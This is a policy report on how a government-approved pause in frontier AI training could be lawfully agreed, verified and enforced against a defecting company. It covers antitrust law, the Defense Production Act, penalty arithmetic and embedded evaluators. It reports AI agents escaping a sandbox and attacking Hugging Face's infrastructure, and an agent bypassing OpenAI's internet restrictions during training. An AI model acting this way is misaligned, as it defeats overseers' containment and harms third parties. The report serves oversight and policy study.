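# Enforcing a government-approved AI pause against a company that breaks it

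## What would a government-approved AI pause be, and how close has one come?

A pause agreement is an agreement among AI developers to stop or slow specified work, such as large training runs, until stated conditions are met. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working model, and the largest runs tend to produce the most capable models, called frontier models. An approved pause is a pause agreement that a government body has authorised, and its signatories are the companies that join it. During 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US government to let rivals coordinate. No approved pause had resulted by early December 2026.

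Government approval could protect the companies that sign a pause agreement from lawsuits over the agreement itself, since American law is hostile to competitors who jointly hold back their products. It could also give someone the power to hold a signatory to its promise. Anthropic asked for the first of these in September 2026. Whether approval would also bring the second depends on its legal form.

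### What the signatories would stop doing

According to lawyers at the American firm Holland & Knight, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies might coordinate on three things: the amount of computing power used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. The lawyers also describe a version with checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain agreed certificates of alignment (evidence that the model reliably does what its makers intend) before developing or deploying it further.

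Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out its steps. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The parties investigate and mitigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds fixed beforehand. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark add that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. An adjudicator is needed because the tests bind a developer only if someone can rule, against its wishes, that its model has failed.

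### Why each company fears that the others will carry on

Favaro and Clark say a single laboratory could pause immediately, but they expect that this would mostly change which one leads. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on every laboratory to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

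A company that cares mostly about the lead does better by carrying on whether or not its rivals keep their promise to hold back. If they keep it, the company can take the lead, and if they break it, holding back hands the lead to them. Its signature therefore means little unless it would lose something by breaking the promise. Favaro and Clark, by contrast, describe Anthropic as a company that would hold back if it could see the others doing the same. Reliable information might be enough for a company like that. But outsiders cannot easily tell which sort of company has signed, and a company's priorities may change as the rewards of leading grow.

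A company could gain considerably by breaking even a short pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He called a six-week delay "very substantial". On those figures, a company that kept training through a pause of three or four months while its rivals complied could gain a clear lead.

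A company defects when it resumes the restricted work while other signatories hold back. It can do so through a secret breach, in which it still claims to comply, or an open withdrawal, in which it gives notice and leaves the agreement before resuming work.

A secret breach and an open withdrawal call for different remedies. A secret breach is hard to find. Favaro and Clark note that a developer can conceal a training run far more easily than a state can conceal a missile silo, and they call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". Once found, though, a secret breach is plainly a broken promise, and the legal question is what penalty follows. A company announces an open withdrawal, so the legal question is whether it had any duty to stay. Good monitoring would therefore catch a secret breach but would not stop a company from withdrawing openly. After an open withdrawal, the other signatories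 know they can restart their own work, so they lose the pause but may not fall far behind, whereas a secret breach could put them months behind before they notice.

### Why rivals would want permission

Rivals cannot safely sign such an agreement on their own because of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover many ordinary contracts, but the Supreme Court has long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge reasonableness in one of two ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without considering their justification.

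Output restrictions normally fall under the per se rule. An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of what they sell. In a passage from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court grouped such limits with price-fixing as agreements that courts "ordinarily" condemn per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. A coordinated pause has this form, since competitors agree not to develop and release products for a time. The word "ordinarily" leaves some room, and Holland & Knight's lawyers think a good deal depends on how the companies frame the agreement. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse in court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. That is sensible advice for avoiding a lawsuit, but companies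 that each set their own timetable have not agreed to a pause.

Felstead finds the same difficulty in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. If the companies sign a formal pausing agreement, they risk per se condemnation. In an intermediate arrangement, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still suppress another company's output. His main worry is that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, which might make a pause work, would also establish the existence and terms of an anticompetitive agreement. Without approval, a plaintiff could therefore use any clause meant to prevent defection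 as evidence against the companies.

The leading case suggests that the companies would struggle to defend a pause on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better outcomes, and an industry could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

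Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because the engineers also argued that the public was in danger, and most people who cross a bridge never hired the engineer. Two arguments remain. The possible harm from AI is larger, and Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable to pauses that are monitored and triggered by test results. A company's general counsel would not want to rely much on either.

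A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages), and class actions can multiply the claims. State attorneys general can also sue, and federal enforcement discretion does not bind them, so a letter from federal officials promising not to sue would remove only part of the risk. Fuller protection has to come from a statute. Felstead observes that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy. Holland & Knight's lawyers say existing statutory safe harbours, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may also help, since it lets competitors make government-approved voluntary agreements and gives them a defence against antitrust suits.

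### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Favaro and Clark published their piece on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company that studies AI's consequences. It was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. If developers had systems for verifying one another's restraint, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic's statement is a forecast rather than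 a commitment, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built.

In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident and the onset of recursive self-improvement as his reasons for wanting to slow down. He proposed that each frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

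Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". But a binding limit on the pace would still be an agreement among rivals to slow specified work, so it would be a pause agreement and raise Sherman Act issues. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would require government support. The Indian Express quoted him as saying the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

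Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace the frontier, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither statement fully endorsed the plan. OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about the law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, then disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and said he saw no need for a waiver for the three to talk about safety.

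Several antitrust experts also doubted that the companies needed a waiver. They pointed to a past statement in which the US antitrust authorities accepted that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This may well be right about conversations between companies, but permission to share information about cyberattacks does not cover an agreement to hold back products, and neither would a waiver limited to "safety conversations".

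Officials in Washington reacted coolly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said a few days after the essay that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He suspected them of wanting barriers to entry. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and added that President Trump would set federal AI policy, so his remarks are not a formal refusal. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers a larger request, in which AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The suspicion has some merit even if the companies are sincere, because rules that bind newcomers as well as leaders tend to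 keep the leaders ahead.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California. They allege a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to slow improvements to the companies' products, and they seek treble damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the customers the alleged agreement may have harmed.

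The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' own words, and have no leaked emails. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that they do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They add that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption, and no agency has compelled the conduct.

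The plaintiffs will probably have trouble proving the element that Felstead stresses, the agreement that Section 1 requires. Chief executives who each say that slowing down would be wise have not obviously agreed to anything. In October the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused the separation, which is a procedural ruling (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). None of the reported rulings addresses whether there was an agreement or whether a pause would be lawful.

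The closest thing to a government-backed agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that it is not legally enforceable. It is also not a pause, because a company could meet all of those terms while training the largest model it can afford.

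On 30 November Amodei (2026) turned from agreement to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a federal law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. This position is in tension with the June offer, in which his own colleagues had wanted a temporary pause to be available. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei, arguing that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. OpenAI's leaders also responded to Amodei on 30 November, proposing adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Their proposal left out both the government's role and the consequences for a company that breaks the rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week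 pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

No pause has been approved. News coverage up to 3 December 2026 shows no antitrust waiver, no ruling on the merits of the class action and no signed pause agreement. By June, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, but there is no sign yet of guidance that would cover a pause.

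Each pause so far has been a company's own decision. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that Altman and his colleagues have also pointed to OpenAI's recent decisions to hold back models. Unless the plaintiffs in California are right about what the companies agreed, neither company has promised its rivals that it will wait, so either can resume when it likes.

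## What would it take to deter a breach, and to prove one?

A signatory thinking of defecting will weigh what it could gain against what it could lose. Call the gain from each month of restricted work g, and the number of months before someone stops the company T. Defection then brings in g × T. Call the penalty F, and the chance that the company ends up paying it p. The penalty deters a company that cares only about money when

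p × F ≥ g × T

To deter a breach, the penalty must be at least the company's gain, g × T, divided by p, the probability that it has to pay. Making the company hand back its gain is enough only if it is certain to pay, because a company that escapes the penalty keeps the whole gain. If the chance of paying is 50%, the penalty must be at least twice the gain.

Here p is the chance that somebody finds the breach, proves it to whoever decides the case, and collects the money. If each step succeeds eight times in ten, the company pays only about half the time.

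### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a company with $70 billion in annual recurring revenue breaks the pause, and having a better model than its rivals raises its revenue by 10%. It would gain $7 billion a year, or about $583 million a month. The $70 billion is based on an unaudited figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

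| Months before someone stops the company | Gain | Penalty needed if p is 50% | Penalty needed if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3.5 billion | $7 billion | $17.5 billion |
| 12 | $7 billion | $14 billion | $35 billion |
| 24 | $14 billion | $28 billion | $70 billion |

With weak detection and a slow response, the necessary penalty equals a whole year's revenue.

The 10% is an assumption, and the estimated gain could be too high or too low. Revenue is not profit, so the true gain may be smaller. But customers who switched to the better model may stay after the restricted work stops. If the extra revenue from a six-month breach lasted another two years, the gain would be $17.5 billion instead of $3.5 billion, and the penalty needed at even odds would be $35 billion. An order that also barred the company from selling or building on the offending model would remove much of that later gain,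 and might deter a breach better than a larger fine would.

### When no fine is large enough

A company cannot pay a fine larger than the amount it can raise. Suppose the defector could raise at most $5 billion. If the odds of being fined are even, its expected loss is at most $2.5 billion, and at $583 million a month its gain exceeds that after a little over four months. Raising the fine to $50 billion would not change this. A bond helps because the money is already on deposit, but it deters only up to the amount deposited.

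A company that expects a decisive lead is harder to deter. Its directors may believe that whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead for good, and that the company can pay a later fine from the proceeds. They would be deterred if they expected somebody to stop the work before the lead became decisive. If a decisive lead takes nine months to gain, a regime that finds and stops a breach within three can deter them with a modest penalty, but one that needs a year will probably fail with any penalty.

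The time available to respond to a breach may also shrink while a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep buying chips, and their computing power is assumed to double every six months, so a country that secretly resumes later in the pause reaches the frozen frontier faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides only while a breach by one would leave the other at least 6.89 months to respond, because a shorter window requires more monitoring than the pause is worth. In the main example, the window falls below that length at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start.

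These dates should not be taken as forecasts, because Gan assumes the payoffs and borrows several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the mechanism seems sound, and it probably works faster between companies than between these two countries. In a variant where the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American developers look more like this variant, since they are a few months apart and all buying chips heavily. But companies under one government should be easier to monitor than rival states, because a court or agency can demand their documents.

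Punishing individuals can also deter breaches that a fine would not. A company might accept a fine in exchange for a valuable lead, but an engineer or executive facing prison has different incentives. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers an international agreement that would make some AI research a crime, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the estimate informal and speculative. The estimate also depends on a criminal statute, which companies cannot create by signing an agreement.

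### When rivals' return is the penalty

The signatories can deter a breach without a court, because if one of them defects, the rest can resume the paused work. Whether this threat deters a company depends on whether it prefers a joint pause to a race. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a description of the AI race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. A company in that position prefers a joint pause to a race, so it would lose something it values if its rivals resumed. A company that expects to win the race does not fear this, and may have signed mainly to slow the others down.

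Even if a company prefers the pause, the threat of ending it deters a breach only if the company values the remaining pause at least as much as it would gain by cheating. At the illustrative gain of $583 million a month, a company whose rivals need three months to notice a secret breach gains $1.75 billion before they respond. If the pause would otherwise have run for another year after that, the company must value it at $146 million a month or more for the threat to work. If only one month would have remained, the company must value that month at the full $1.75 billion. The threat therefore becomes weaker as a fixed end date approaches. This is less of a problem for a pause that ends when safety conditions are met, because nobody knows which month will be the last.

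The threat is strongest against open withdrawal, because the other parties learn of it at once. It deters a secret breach only to the extent that monitoring is likely to detect one.

The threat must also be believable. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach in time restarts its own work only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and danger. A company that signed because it feared catastrophe might hesitate to restart. Joint safety research makes the pause more valuable to each signatory, which helps keep them in. When both countries in the model commit to verified safety work, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

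If rivals carry out their threat to resume, the defector may regret its choice, but everyone who wanted the pause for safety loses it too. A fine or court order can punish one company while the rest keep holding back, which is the main reason to have penalties as well. A court needs evidence before it can punish a company, but a nervous rival may resume on a rumour, so good evidence that a company is complying is nearly as useful as evidence that it is not.

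Anthropic's history shows how weak a promise is without either deterrent. The company had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it rolled back this commitment in February in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules. Anthropic had made no binding agreement with anyone else, so it could change the terms on its own.

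### What the rule has to define

Before anyone can punish a breach, the agreement has to say what the signatories may not do. Amodei suggested that it could restrict computing power, the type of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI, which are progressively harder to define.

A numerical limit on computing power, such as a cap on the total calculations in one training run, catches the largest runs but leaves room for progress in algorithms and data. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which is far less than a frontier developer owns. Experiments this small leave little physical trace, so compute records are much less useful for detecting them than for detecting a large run. Scher adds that ideas which work in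 small experiments often fail at scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need large, more visible tests. A compute limit would probably slow the arrival of stronger models while allowing companies to save up improvements until the pause ends.

Limits on the type of training run depend on technical terms whose meaning can shift. Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Both stages can make a model more capable. Anthropic's autumn delay applied to pretraining and OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, so an agreement that named only one stage would have covered only one of them.

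The use of AI to improve AI has no obvious boundary. Engineers at these companies use models to write ordinary code, and some of that code trains the next model. An agreement could perhaps limit something a company can record, such as the computing power that AI agents use for research without human approval, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as research. Scher expects that AI systems may do most AI research in future, and thinks this would both hinder and help inspectors. Models are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but watching them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

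### How much turned on OpenAI's wording

OpenAI paused work twice in the late summer of 2026, and its statements show how much a pause can differ from the way it is described. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) sounds sweeping, but the article refers to "some aspects" of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a still narrower pause, covering "reinforcement learning (RL) training on our latest models intended for deployment". That description excluded pretraining and models that OpenAI did not intend to release. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

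OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and by 1 September it was holding back some smaller experimental runs instead. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about its new flagship model, described the August measure as a pause of "certain frontier training". In another post that month, OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research".

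None of this was improper, because OpenAI had promised its rivals nothing. But if it had signed an agreement to "pause frontier training", its lawyers could truthfully have said that it had paused, even while it was training models that a competitor could truthfully have called frontier models.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company decided to halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" involving the models it called its "most capable". (Inference means running a trained model.) This can be read in two ways. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped. If it applies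 to the whole list, training without tools could continue, which would normally include pretraining. The newspaper's summary took the first reading. When the pause ended, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, which fits the second reading better but does not settle the question. The quoted sentence also does not identify the "most capable" models.

OpenAI had said it would not resume training until it had confirmed the fix and tested its systems further, and it judged for itself when it had done so. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Had OpenAI been a signatory relying on its own judgement, its rivals could have held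 back for 22 days after it restarted. At the illustrative rate, those days would be worth about $420 million.

A usable rule would name the covered models or give a test for identifying them, and it would list the permitted work. It would also require notice before a restart and specify who confirms that the conditions for restarting are met.

### Who decides that a company broke it

The September incident also tested OpenAI's procedure for stopping its own work. In August the company had described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have violated a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Business Standard reports that the September run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have,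 and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. These people all worked for one employer and had good reason to agree, so rival companies arguing over a run worth billions of dollars would do worse.

An agreement could borrow the sensible part of that design, its presumption. If a run appeared to exceed the limit, the company would have to stop it unless it could quickly show that the run was allowed. Stopping a permitted run would delay training by a few days, which is less serious than letting a prohibited run continue and possibly ending the pause for the other signatories. The presumption would need a limit, or companies could use groundless accusations to delay their rivals.

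An agreement could let the company itself, a shared auditor, a government official or a court decide whether there was a breach and what happens next. The company can decide fastest but has the worst conflict of interest. A shared auditor can rule on technical facts within days, but can impose only what the contract allows. An official or court can impose consequences, but usually takes longer. It could work to have the auditor decide whether a run exceeded the agreed limit and order a temporary stop, while an official or court sets the penalty. Without government approval, this arrangement would carry the antitrust risk that Felstead sees in any shared auditor whose finding about one company stops work at another.

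### What embedded evaluators can show

To prove a breach of a compute limit, an accuser must show that a particular run took place while the pause was in force, that it exceeded the limit, and that no exception covered it. Testing the finished model comes too late to stop the breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety, arguing that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

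Embedded evaluators can observe a company's work more closely. On 15 October Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, with limited redactions for matters such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

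Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive and says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. A rival would want that information before trusting a pause. Handing it over directly would also create a legal problem, since Felstead lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the antitrust risks of collaboration between laboratories. An evaluator could avoid both problems by reading the records and telling the other signatories only whether the company had complied. METR's current task is to assess risk, and nobody has asked it to certify a pause.

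OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. An evaluator with access to one selected run can learn a good deal about that run but cannot establish that the company is doing no other restricted work, which is what a pause depends on.

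Publication terms also affect whether a breach can be proved. Apollo Research, another of the four, cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Rivals would probably regard a refusal to attest as a warning and might resume work because of it, but a court would want the evidence itself.

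The evaluators' independence is another weakness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies admit evaluators voluntarily and still control much of what they see. Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

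Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside large banks. Scher compares them to the full-time resident inspectors that the US nuclear regulator has kept at every plant since 1978. In both industries, inspectors answer to a public body that can impose penalties. METR cannot fine anyone, but it can publish, which may be enough to alert rivals.

### Compute records and whistleblowers

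A large training run leaves records that can serve as evidence. Logs from the computing cluster can show how many chips a job used and for how long, and the developer's experiment records can show what it was training. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own usage and billing data, which is harder to dispute than the accused company's own records. Section 708 has its own record-keeping requirements, but the parties to any pause should also specify these technical records and agree how long to keep them. Otherwise they may end up arguing about missing logs instead of the run itself.

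Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, and several suit a known company better than a secret state project. An AI system could review a developer's code and report only whether it found restricted research, without showing proprietary details to human inspectors. Someone would have to check that the review covered the right code and that the reviewing system was reliable. Inspectors could also test models for gains in ability that the declared training does not explain. Such a gain would justify an investigation but not prove a breach, since the company might have found a better method within the rules.

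Most of the literature on verification concerns treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors, and aims to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude. A pause among American companies would be easier to verify, because the government knows who they are and courts can compel their staff to testify. Even so, no single source of evidence is likely to be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, notes that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but have been much less clear about how to combine them so that one makes up for another's weaknesses.

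Whistleblowers can fill gaps in the records, because an employee can report work that no inspector knew to ask about and explain what a set of logs means. Scher places them first among his methods for finding secret projects. His model is the reward programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, under the Dodd-Frank Act. It pays informants between 10% and 30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. On the $7 billion penalty in the worked example, an informant would receive between $700 million and $2.1 billion. Few training teams would keep a secret when offered that much. The programme works, however, because the regulator collects the penalty and a statute protects the informant from retaliation. Companies could write a reward into their own agreement, but they would have to fund it and could not provide the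 same legal protection.

Scher also suggests periodic attestations, in which five or more employees from different divisions each declare that no restricted research is active or planned. An attestation proves little when signed, but if other evidence of a breach appears, it identifies people who either knew of the work or failed to ask. Each of them then has a personal reason to tell investigators what happened.

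## What does approval under the Defense Production Act give a pause?

If the government hasn't approved a pause, a plaintiff could argue that the terms that might make it effective are evidence of an unlawful agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a way to avoid this. It requires officials to monitor the agreements they approve, but it contains no fine or other penalty for a signatory that breaks an agreement's terms.

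### How an agreement wins approval

Under the U.S. Code, the President must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to its preparedness programmes. He can delegate the remaining work to a Senate-confirmed official, who becomes the sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's permission to begin.

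Companies and officials then draft the agreement at meetings chaired by the sponsor and attended by representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC. The sponsor must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days ahead and keep a verbatim transcript. Anyone interested may attend unless the meeting covers a subject that federal law lets agencies discuss in private, such as trade secrets.

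The Act's defence covers only agreements "initiated by the President", so companies cannot draft a pause among themselves and then ask the government to approve it. They can lobby a department to start one. The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that OpenAI's lobbyist described would not gain protection if the government later approved a pause.

Once the agreement is drafted, its sponsor must certify in writing that it is necessary for its defence purpose and send Congress a copy of it. The Attorney General must then find, also in writing, that this purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or with no agreement. The agreement can take effect once the Attorney General publishes this finding in the Federal Register. It lasts five years, and the two officials can extend it by repeating the certification and finding.

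Signatories may also adopt a plan of action, which is a documented method for carrying out the agreement. The plan needs the same two findings. In a pause, the agreement could set out the purpose and procedures, and the plan could contain the compute limit and the tests that trigger a halt. Changing the limit later would probably require new findings unless the plan already provided for the change.

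The Attorney General's finding would probably be the hardest to obtain. Opponents would say that embedded evaluators and joint safety research restrict competition less than a pause would. They could add that Anthropic delayed its own pretraining without any agreement, and that Amodei now opposes a pause. Supporters could answer, as Favaro and Clark argued in June, that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who leads. If the Attorney General agreed, separate pauses would not count as a real alternative to a joint one.

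No Attorney General has publicly refused a proposed agreement, according to a law-firm primer on Section 708 that Mondaq carried in October 2026. The primer explains that sponsors and antitrust officials usually settle an agreement's structure before the sponsors seek final approval. A doubtful proposal is therefore likely to be dropped early, without a public refusal, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence that a proposed pause would be approved.

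### Whether a pause counts as national defence

Section 708 now allows agreements that "help provide for the national defense". Until Congress deleted the requirement in 2009, agreements had to serve defence by developing preparedness programmes and by expanding productive capacity and supply beyond what essential civilian demand required. A pause could hardly have met that test, since its purpose is to produce less.

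The older wording remains in a 1981 rule of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the use of voluntary agreements. In August 2026 the rule, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* in the Code of Federal Regulations, described agreements as a means of "expanding productive capacity and supply". It also requires FEMA's administrator to approve the sponsor's certification.

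An agency rule should not override a statute that Congress has since widened. But the defence is available only to companies that comply with both the regulations and the statute, so a plaintiff would raise any mismatch between the two. A sponsor could avoid the problem by writing new rules. The Energy Department did this for its nuclear-fuel agreement, according to the department's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*. New rules need the Attorney General's approval and normally at least 30 days of public comment.

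National defence under the Act already covers much more than weapons. *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020) describes how Trump delegated his Section 708 powers to two departments in March 2020 so that they could respond to COVID-19. If responding to a pandemic qualifies as national defence, responding to AI agents that break out of a test and attack another company's infrastructure might too.

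The greater difficulty is that the government has used Section 708 to increase supply. Toto and colleagues note that the government approved 30 agreements within a year of the Act's passage, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and tactical trucks. The 2020 order aimed to expand production and distribution of medical resources. Both uses in Trump's second term were also meant to increase supply.

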